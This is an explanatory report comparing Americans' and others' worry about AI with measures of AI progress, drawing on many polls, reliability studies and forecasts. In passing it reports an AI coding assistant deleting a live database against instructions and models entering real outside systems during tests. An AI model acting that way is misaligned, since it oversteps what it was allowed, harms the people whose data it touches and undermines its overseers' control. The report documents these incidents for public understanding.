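# Public worry about AI risk and doubts about the pace of AI progress

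## What is being compared: worry about AI and progress in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising pictures or carrying out a plan. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have come to use AI daily, and many have grown uneasy about it. Over the same years, observers have disagreed about how fast AI is improving, and in 2025 many of them thought it had stopped improving. People's worry about AI often does not rise and fall with how fast they think it is improving.

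In a May 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 39% of American adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and about level with 2023, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Respondents also tended to rate AI below people at every task Gallup had asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice. These two views are compatible, since someone may call AI harmful because they think it gives bad medical advice, or because they expect employers to use it despite its faults. "Worry" and "progress" each cover several things, so a comparison between them depends on which ones a person has in mind.

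### What people mean by worry

Concern here means the unease about AI that a person states in answer to a particular survey question, and it depends heavily on the question. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. In the Bentley survey, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. These questions differ in whose jobs they cover and in whether they concern AI or technology in general, so neither is the true measure of "worry about jobs". On pace, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents in an AP-NORC Center poll gave that answer. Respondents can say "too fast" without any estimate of how fast AI is improving.

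Salience is the weight an issue carries against other issues, for example when people vote. It can be very low even when concern is high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters polled, did not name AI. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). Economic matters drew 29%, and AI fell short of the 4% required to appear in Pew's chart. This is a harsh test of salience, because an issue that was everyone's second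 choice would score zero.

People can support AI regulation without letting it decide their vote. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reported that 81% of voters call it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan "for AI regulation and job protection". The poll, from a policy group called the Rainey Center, asked about both subjects together, so a voter who cares only about jobs also counts towards the 81%. Respondents can also agree that a candidate should have a plan without giving anything up.

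Policy attention is the time and action that officials give an issue, including hearings, letters, bills, laws and investigations. Officials respond in part to what they think voters care about. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the 2026 midterm elections, 6% included AI or data centers and 93% included inflation and the cost of living. This seems a fair measure of salience, but it does not show how much attention Congress will give AI, because legislators can spend months on a subject that few voters rank among their top issues.

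### What people mean by progress

Capability is what an AI system can do at its best on a defined task. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, converts such scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A four-hour horizon at 50% means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It does not mean the system can work alone for four hours, a misreading that METR (2026) has corrected.

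Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or a similar one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into several parts, including the consistency of outcomes. To measure this, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two systems can both score 50% on an ordinary benchmark but differ widely on this measure. If one solves the same half of the tasks on every run, its *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, its *p* settles at 0.5 over many runs and its consistency at 0. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found large gains in accuracy and only small ones in overall reliability.

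Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology. AI adoption has been quick in the United States. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work.

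The economic payoff of AI is the gain in output or productivity from its use, and it can lag far behind that use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point.

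Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to handle refunds. Last year's version got 60 in 100 right, and this year's gets 90. The engineer who tests it sees a big improvement. But nobody can tell beforehand which ten will go wrong, so a clerk still checks all hundred, and the manager, who looks at wages and waiting times, sees almost no improvement. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. METR notes that for some tasks, automation is not worth having below a 98% success rate. A customer whose refund was mishandled may well tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good.

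### AGI, existential risk and uneven progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ enough to move a forecast by years. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for the UK government, define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. For its panel of forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set out something easier to check:

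- The system must be on sale.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

Without such conditions, whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on who picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party claiming to have reached AGI also chooses what to test. For some policy purposes, the label may not matter much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for rules tied to specific capabilities because a system could be dangerous in hacking or biological research before it met any definition of AGI.

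Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Surveys and panels often ask about something related but different. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, which could leave most of humanity alive. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, interprets this as a belief that the risk exists. That interpretation is reasonable, but we can infer little from the result about how large people think the risk is. When The Argument asked whether extinction was *likely*, 27% said it was.

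Uneven progress means fast improvement on some tasks and slow improvement on others. Specialists often call it "jagged", a word that goes back to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes that experiment as one of its starting points. Management consultants in the experiment did better with AI on some realistic tasks and worse on others that looked similar. Later tests also found large gaps. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software work. In November 2026, the best of eight models scored 65.6% on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, even with three tries at each. The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard for models, though, so the score is evidence that such gaps exist, but not of how common they are.

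### Three kinds of doubter

Some doubters say that progress has stalled and that new models are barely better than old ones. This view gained ground around OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. When many people hold it, there is a perceived slowdown, whether or not measurements agree. As a claim about capability, it has proved wrong. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress could still level off later, and Bengio and colleagues kept a plateau among their plausible scenarios for 2030.

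Others, most famously Narayanan and Kapoor, accept that the technology is improving but expect it to spread slowly. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption, and diffusion (the wider social process through which use grows), each with its own limit on speed. They cite electricity as a precedent. It did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that their argument stands however fast methods improve. If so, no benchmark result can refute it, and the relevant evidence is hours of use and output per worker.

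A third group thinks present systems are unreliable and therefore dangerous. This group overlaps considerably with the slow-spread view, since Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the reliability study with Rabanser. One of their older examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that somebody had already spotted the problem. More recently, Rabanser and colleagues note, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. For people in this group, a poor opinion of AI's performance is a reason to worry more. The group may be large. In an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues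 cite, unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. That would partly explain Gallup's pair of answers.

### Chronology

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- January 2025: Bengio and colleagues publish the first International AI Safety Report.
- April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish *AI as Normal Technology*.
- August 2025: OpenAI launches GPT-5, and talk of a slowdown spreads.
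- 3 February 2026: The second International AI Safety Report describes rapid but "jagged" progress.
- 8 May 2026: METR publishes its time horizon for the Mythos preview.
- Late July 2026: Gallup publishes *Americans Cool Toward AI*.
- July to October 2026: Anthropic and other developers disclose that their models entered real outside systems during tests.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterms, with the economy and the state of democracy as top issues in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

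### What each kind of evidence can show

An opinion poll with a probability sample, one drawn at random from the population, can show how many people gave a certain answer at a certain time, but not whether the danger from AI is real. Polls of panels that anyone can join are less reliable. Roser recalls one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; Pew put the same question to a random sample and got 3%. Even in good polls, trends need care because the wording of a question can change. Pew treats its question on concern and excitement as one series from 2021, although the wording that year was different, with an introductory definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

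Tests of AI systems can show capability on the tasks in the test, but they are much weaker evidence of usefulness. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is remarkably little evidence of its ability to practise law. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evaluation gap". The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval for that length from under two hours to over twenty. To measure the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than it has.

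Expert panels record what informed people expect, and their organisers can later score the short-range forecasts. Forecasts about AGI or extinction have no track record to score, and they may depend as much on who is on the panel as on what the panellists know. Experiments on opinion can establish that a message changed people's answers, because researchers randomly choose who sees it, but an effect measured minutes later may not last. Studies of news coverage count what journalists published, but finding out how readers interpreted it requires other evidence.

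The policy record includes dates and texts, so we can see that a hearing followed an incident, though we can seldom prove that the hearing would not have happened without it. We can reason about what follows if progress is slow or systems are unreliable, but we need the tests to judge whether either is true.

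## Opinion polls: how public worry has moved since 2021

Americans' worry about AI jumped in 2023. It then levelled off or fell, depending on the question, and by the spring of 2026 it was back at about its 2023 level on the main measures and above it on a few others. Most surveys give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, so this section relies heavily on the few polls that have repeated a question for long enough to show these changes.

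### The repeated questions

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the full series, given in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share "more concerned than excited" was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

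Nearly all of that rise happened in less than eight months. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks when the December 2022 survey took place. By early August 2023, the "equally" group had shrunk from 46% to 36% and the "more excited" group from 15% to 10%, so most of the newly concerned seem to have come from that first group.

Pew's change of wording after 2021 can't explain the jump in worry, because the surveys before and after the jump both used the new wording. The change does make it less certain that worry held steady between 2021 and 2022, since opinion may have moved a little while the new wording pushed answers the other way.

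Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In 2023, 40% chose more harm. That fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in May 2026. Gallup also found that 27% of adults now trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

The polling company YouGov asks a more extreme question, which is how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% among 1,099 adult citizens around the start of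 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Question | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37%, 38% | 52% | 51%, 50% | 52% (June) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | 40% | 31% (2025) | 39% (May) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April) |

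All three 2026 figures are within a point of the same pollster's first 2023 figure. The recent rises in the Gallup and YouGov figures therefore reversed earlier dips, while Pew's figure had barely dipped.

YouGov's figure has probably risen since. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. The national figure must by then have passed its 2023 level, unless moderates had become much less worried.

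Worry has risen more clearly on other questions. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of the rise may come from people making up their minds, since the share without an answer fell from 18% to 11%, but "more good" also fell, from 38% to 34%. Among employed people, concern that AI may make their own job obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026.

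The timing of the rise also differs between questions. The share of people telling YouGov that they expect AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, but was little changed at 46% the following spring. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no clear change between early spring and summer 2026 in the share expecting AI to be bad for the country (42%, then 39%). In September, AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reported that Americans had grown more pessimistic about AI as their use of it increased.

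### Which changes are larger than sampling error

Even a random sample usually misses the true figure, because of who happens to be in it. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people give an answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of such samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. To get the standard error of the difference between two separate samples, we square their standard errors, add them and take the square root.

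Take Pew's change from 50% to 52%. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and the 2026 sample was 3,488.

- The standard error for 2025 is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023), or about 0.7 percentage points.
- The standard error for 2026 is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488), or about 0.8 points.
- The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points.

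The two-point change is inside that margin, so it is not good evidence of a rise. The true margin is a little wider because Pew weights its answers to match the population, which adds some error. Pew's published margin for 2026 is 1.8 points, while the simple formula gives 1.7. Widening both years' margins in the same proportion brings the margin for the difference to about 2.3 points. The published percentages are also rounded, so the unrounded change could be anywhere between one and three points.

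The 15-point rise from 37% to 52% is well outside the margin of error. Even if Pew had interviewed only 1,000 people in 2021, far fewer than in either of its recent surveys, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.4 points.

YouGov's samples are smaller. Its stated margin of error for the 2026 survey is 3.8 points, so two surveys of that size would need to differ by more than about 5.4 points for the change to be statistically significant. The recovery from 36% to 45% passes that threshold, and the rise from 37% to 43% barely passes it. The step from 43% to 45% is too small on its own. These comparisons assume random sampling, but YouGov draws its respondents from volunteers.

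### Wording, middle options and volunteers

How a pollster asks can matter more than sampling error. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all of them probability samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. How lopsided those views look depends a lot on the answers people could choose from. These are four of the five:

| Survey | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
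| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions within two months of each other. Gallup offered a middle answer, and negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one. Quinnipiac did not, and the ratio was well under two to one. Many people who say "more good" when they have to choose seem to prefer "equal" when it is available, and mildly positive people seem to do this more than mildly negative ones. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac telephoned people and asked about their own daily lives, while Gallup used a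 web survey. Still, it would be badly wrong to quote "39% say more harm than good" beside "55% say more harm than good" as evidence of a change.

The fifth survey, by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, measured how strongly people felt. In October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Roser left out polls of volunteer panels, and YouGov's series on human extinction comes from such a panel. YouGov weights its respondents by age, education, past vote and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for whatever makes someone sign up to answer surveys, particularly online surveys about technology. I expect the series to be more reliable for tracking changes in worry than for measuring its level, as long as this bias stays roughly constant.

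### Worry about human survival

Readers objected that earlier questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", might have influenced YouGov's first result on extinction. Within days, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens. The new poll first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes and let people answer that AI could not cause it. Again, 46% expressed concern about AI.

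That is reassuring about the order of the questions, but the same poll gives a reason to be cautious about the level of concern. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, while 66% were concerned about extinction through nuclear weapons, which is illogical because the first includes the second. YouGov concluded that people are more likely to express concern about a cause when it is named, which would apply to AI too. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

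People can also be "concerned" about something without worrying much about it. In the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults, partly to replicate YouGov's work, and asked how much they worried about negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

The highest recent figure, the 73% mentioned earlier, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's news release introduces the result as "following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so the subject was prominent in the news when people answered.

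Quinnipiac's question about human survival seems to be new. It compared its September result on daily harm with March's (53% against 55%) but gave no earlier figure for human survival, and the subject isn't on the list of questions it had repeated by March. We therefore can't tell whether the 73% is a rise. It is far above YouGov's 45% from April, but Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of". YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. The September warnings may also have raised the figure, but we can't separate their effect from that of the wording with these two polls.

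A Politico poll that month has the same difficulty. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, again after warnings from industry figures. Landymore (2026) reported the same poll under a headline that greatly overstates it, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. In April, YouGov let people pick any words that described their feelings about AI, and 54% picked "cautious" while 23% picked "scared".

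### What people worry about

In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI causing human extinction, a smaller share than for any of the 15 more ordinary dangers the survey covered. Each respondent was shown a random ten of those 15. Misleading fake video and audio came first at 63%, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%), political propaganda (56%) and the loss of privacy (54%). The replacement of human jobs was at 45%.

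Job losses rank higher when pollsters ask what people expect AI to do than when they ask how strongly people feel about it. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years was 79%, up from 73% in 2025.

People are less worried about their own jobs, and it is less clear that this worry is growing. YouGov found that 35% of workers were concerned in July 2023 that AI would take their job or reduce their hours, and 36% in April 2026, with almost no movement in between. Quinnipiac's question about jobs becoming obsolete did show a rise, as noted above. The share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. People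 may well expect AI to destroy jobs in general and still think their own is safe.

In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. A majority, 52%, chose humans, and 33% chose agents. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month.

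Electricity bills are a newer complaint, directed at the data centers that run AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, according to Texas Scorecard (2026), 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, ahead of the 64% who gave water use. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. It interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, and their answers moved by about as much, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise. Opinion of AI's overall impact, however, stayed flat over those months.

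### Age and party

Pew's national figure has been flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The other age groups moved by three points or less. McClain and Park emphasise the rise among the young, which is the more striking change, but the national figure would have risen without the fall among people aged 50 to 64.

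Gallup's figures for adults under 30 are similar. In 2024, 27% thought AI did more harm than good, and in 2026, 47% did. Pew also found in 2026 that 73% of this age group expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

Whether the young are the *most* worried depends on the question. On Pew's question, people aged 65 and over are still the most worried by a small margin, at 59%. The young were already far more worried about extinction in April 2023, when YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about it, against 30% of those 65 and over. Annenberg found that 53% of the under-30s expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, against 25% of the oldest group. Annenberg had only a little over 200 respondents under 30, so the margin of error for that group is roughly nine points, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

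Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but Democrats are now more worried. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The share of Republicans fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

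That gap is modest, but it is wider when polls ask how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. On jobs, Annenberg found that 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected a negative impact. These polls can't establish why the parties switched places. Possible explanations include the change of president, AI companies' closeness to the new administration, and a difference in how each party's supporters see job losses.

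### Other countries

Surveys from more than 30 countries show a different pattern from the American one. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, the share of respondents across these countries who think AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%.

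Those two results add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 11% of them were both nervous and positive. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so its question can't properly register a rise in both. Someone in the "equally" group who became more excited and more concerned by the same amount would stay in that group.

American answers are much less favourable. In April 2026, YouGov found that 31% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive and 46% expected them to be negative. The questions differ, and people can see benefits more easily in a product than in a technology's effect on society, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 31% and 59%.

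Southeast Asia is among the most optimistic regions. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. In India, however, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the most in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two. Nervousness rose there even though more than 80% of employees use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide.

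In the United States, people who use AI more are less worried about some risks and more worried about others. Annenberg found in summer 2026 that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But in YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026, during the same run of public warnings, that worry was growing in Britain too.

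## What the public thinks AI can do, and how that relates to worry

The polls give little support to the idea that worry is rising because people have noticed AI becoming more capable. Americans rate AI's abilities slightly higher than they did in 2023, yet the main measures of worry are about where they were then. When worry rose in early 2025, trust in AI's answers was falling. Lack of control and distrust of the people in charge of AI explain the poll results better, though not all of them.

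### Ratings of AI's abilities

Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at several tasks. The share who said AI does worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that shift was toward the view that AI does about as well as people, and hardly any was toward the view that it does better. Opinion of AI's hiring recommendations barely changed. Helping students with homework was the only task for which the share who said AI does better rose, and it rose only from 26% to 29%.

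If these ratings drove worry, worry should have risen between the two surveys, but the share saying AI does more harm than good was almost the same in both. This is a weak test, because shifts of five to seven points may be too small to visibly affect overall worry. Gallup's comparison also has no task ratings for 2025, when that share dipped, so we can't tell whether the ratings dipped too.

YouGov's polls of its volunteer panel fill part of that gap. YouGov has repeatedly asked people whether they trust AI to provide accurate information, and asked about human extinction in the same polls. The figures below come from YouGov (2024), a second YouGov poll late that year, YouGov (2025) and YouGov's spring 2026 survey.

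| Poll | Little or no trust in AI's accuracy | Concerned that AI will end the human race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in 2024 | 45% | 39% |
| Late 2024 | 40% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 43% | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 45% |

Between late 2024 and June 2025, distrust of AI's accuracy rose by ten points and concern about extinction rose by seven. The simple explanation predicts that concern would fall as people became less impressed with AI's answers. Distrust may have eased by April 2026, though the five-point change is within the margin of error for samples this small, and concern had not fallen.

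People may believe that an AI is more accurate than a human and still not trust it to work alone. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and 14% wanted only the human. Some of those who wanted both may have thought that two readers catch more mistakes than one.

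Greater AI ability can also make people more hopeful. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, 57% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. For jobs, 12% expected a positive impact and 58% a negative one. More capable AI would plausibly find more drugs and replace more workers, so someone who hears about an AI breakthrough could become more hopeful about medicine and more worried about work.

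Worry also differs between countries. A YouGov survey found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in five western European countries. Differences in what the technology can do are unlikely to explain this, since people in all nine countries have access to much the same AI products.

### "Faster than expected" and "too fast"

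Quinnipiac also found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. In October, AP-NORC asked instead whether the pace was right, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

People who say AI is progressing "faster than expected" are comparing it with their own earlier forecast, while people who say "too fast" are comparing it with the speed they would like. A radiologist who correctly predicted today's AI may think it is arriving too fast because her hospital has no rules for it. A patient with a rare disease may be astonished by the progress and still want more. In one poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, and in another, 51% said it is developing faster than they expected. If both polls describe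 the same population, at least 13% of Americans think AI is developing too fast but are not surprised by its speed.

People can also come to think AI is moving "too fast" without any change in AI, for example if they lose confidence that the government can keep up. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center quoted a respondent who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI. Someone with that view might still think progress was too fast even if AI research slowed down.

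Party differences suggest that the two questions measure different things. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to tell Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than expected (58% against 51%), but much more likely to tell AP-NORC that it was developing too fast (about three quarters against half). The larger gap may be recent, since YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly". By October President Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI down, which may have changed some Republicans' views, although differences between the polls could also explain part of the change.

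The answer options matter here too. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure. However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among those who picked a speed, 75% in Pew's survey and about 65% in AP-NORC's thought AI was advancing too fast.

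These polls give little sign that the perception of a slowdown in 2025 spread far beyond people who follow AI closely. Seven months after GPT-5 launched, only 8% of Americans said AI's pace was slower than they had expected. But respondents may have been thinking of expectations from years earlier, so many could have been surprised by ChatGPT in 2022 and unimpressed by everything since.

### Is AI overhyped, and what will it become?

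In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 36% of adults surveyed in June 2025 said AI had been made a smaller deal than it really is, 21% said a bigger deal, and 36% said people had described it about right. These results point against many AI insiders' assumption that the public is tired of hype. The question covered everything respondents had heard or read about AI, from friends as well as from the media, so the results don't measure opinions of journalism alone. It also didn't separate AI's dangers from its benefits, so someone who thinks the dangers get too little attention would give the same answer as someone who thinks the benefits do.

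*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey on whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did.

| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% |
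| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |
| Computers or robots that do all jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 13.1% |

More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match humans at every job. These answers look inconsistent, because a superintelligent machine should be able to do any job. The wording may explain some of the difference, since "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine might escape human control without being able to do either. Timing seems to matter too, since more people expected human-level machines than superintelligence within ten years. Superintelligence led overall only because many people expected it later, when perhaps almost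 anything seems possible.

The survey also shows that people who expect AI to be powerful can disagree about its effects, so high expectations don't determine how worried someone is. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Their "optimists" (47%) and "ambivalents" (42%) were both likely to expect medical breakthroughs, with probabilities of 96% and 81%. But the probability of expecting mass unemployment was 21% among optimists and 70% among ambivalents. For uncontrollable superintelligence, the figures were 11% and 65%.

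The remaining 11%, whom the researchers called sceptics, mostly expected little from AI, good or bad. Only 8% of them expected mass unemployment. Some worries, such as losing jobs or control to AI, may therefore almost require a belief that it will be powerful, though that belief may not be enough to cause them. However, sceptics were twice as likely as optimists to expect serious damage to democracy (28% against 14%). AI could plausibly do such damage by producing falsehoods cheaply, even if it isn't especially capable.

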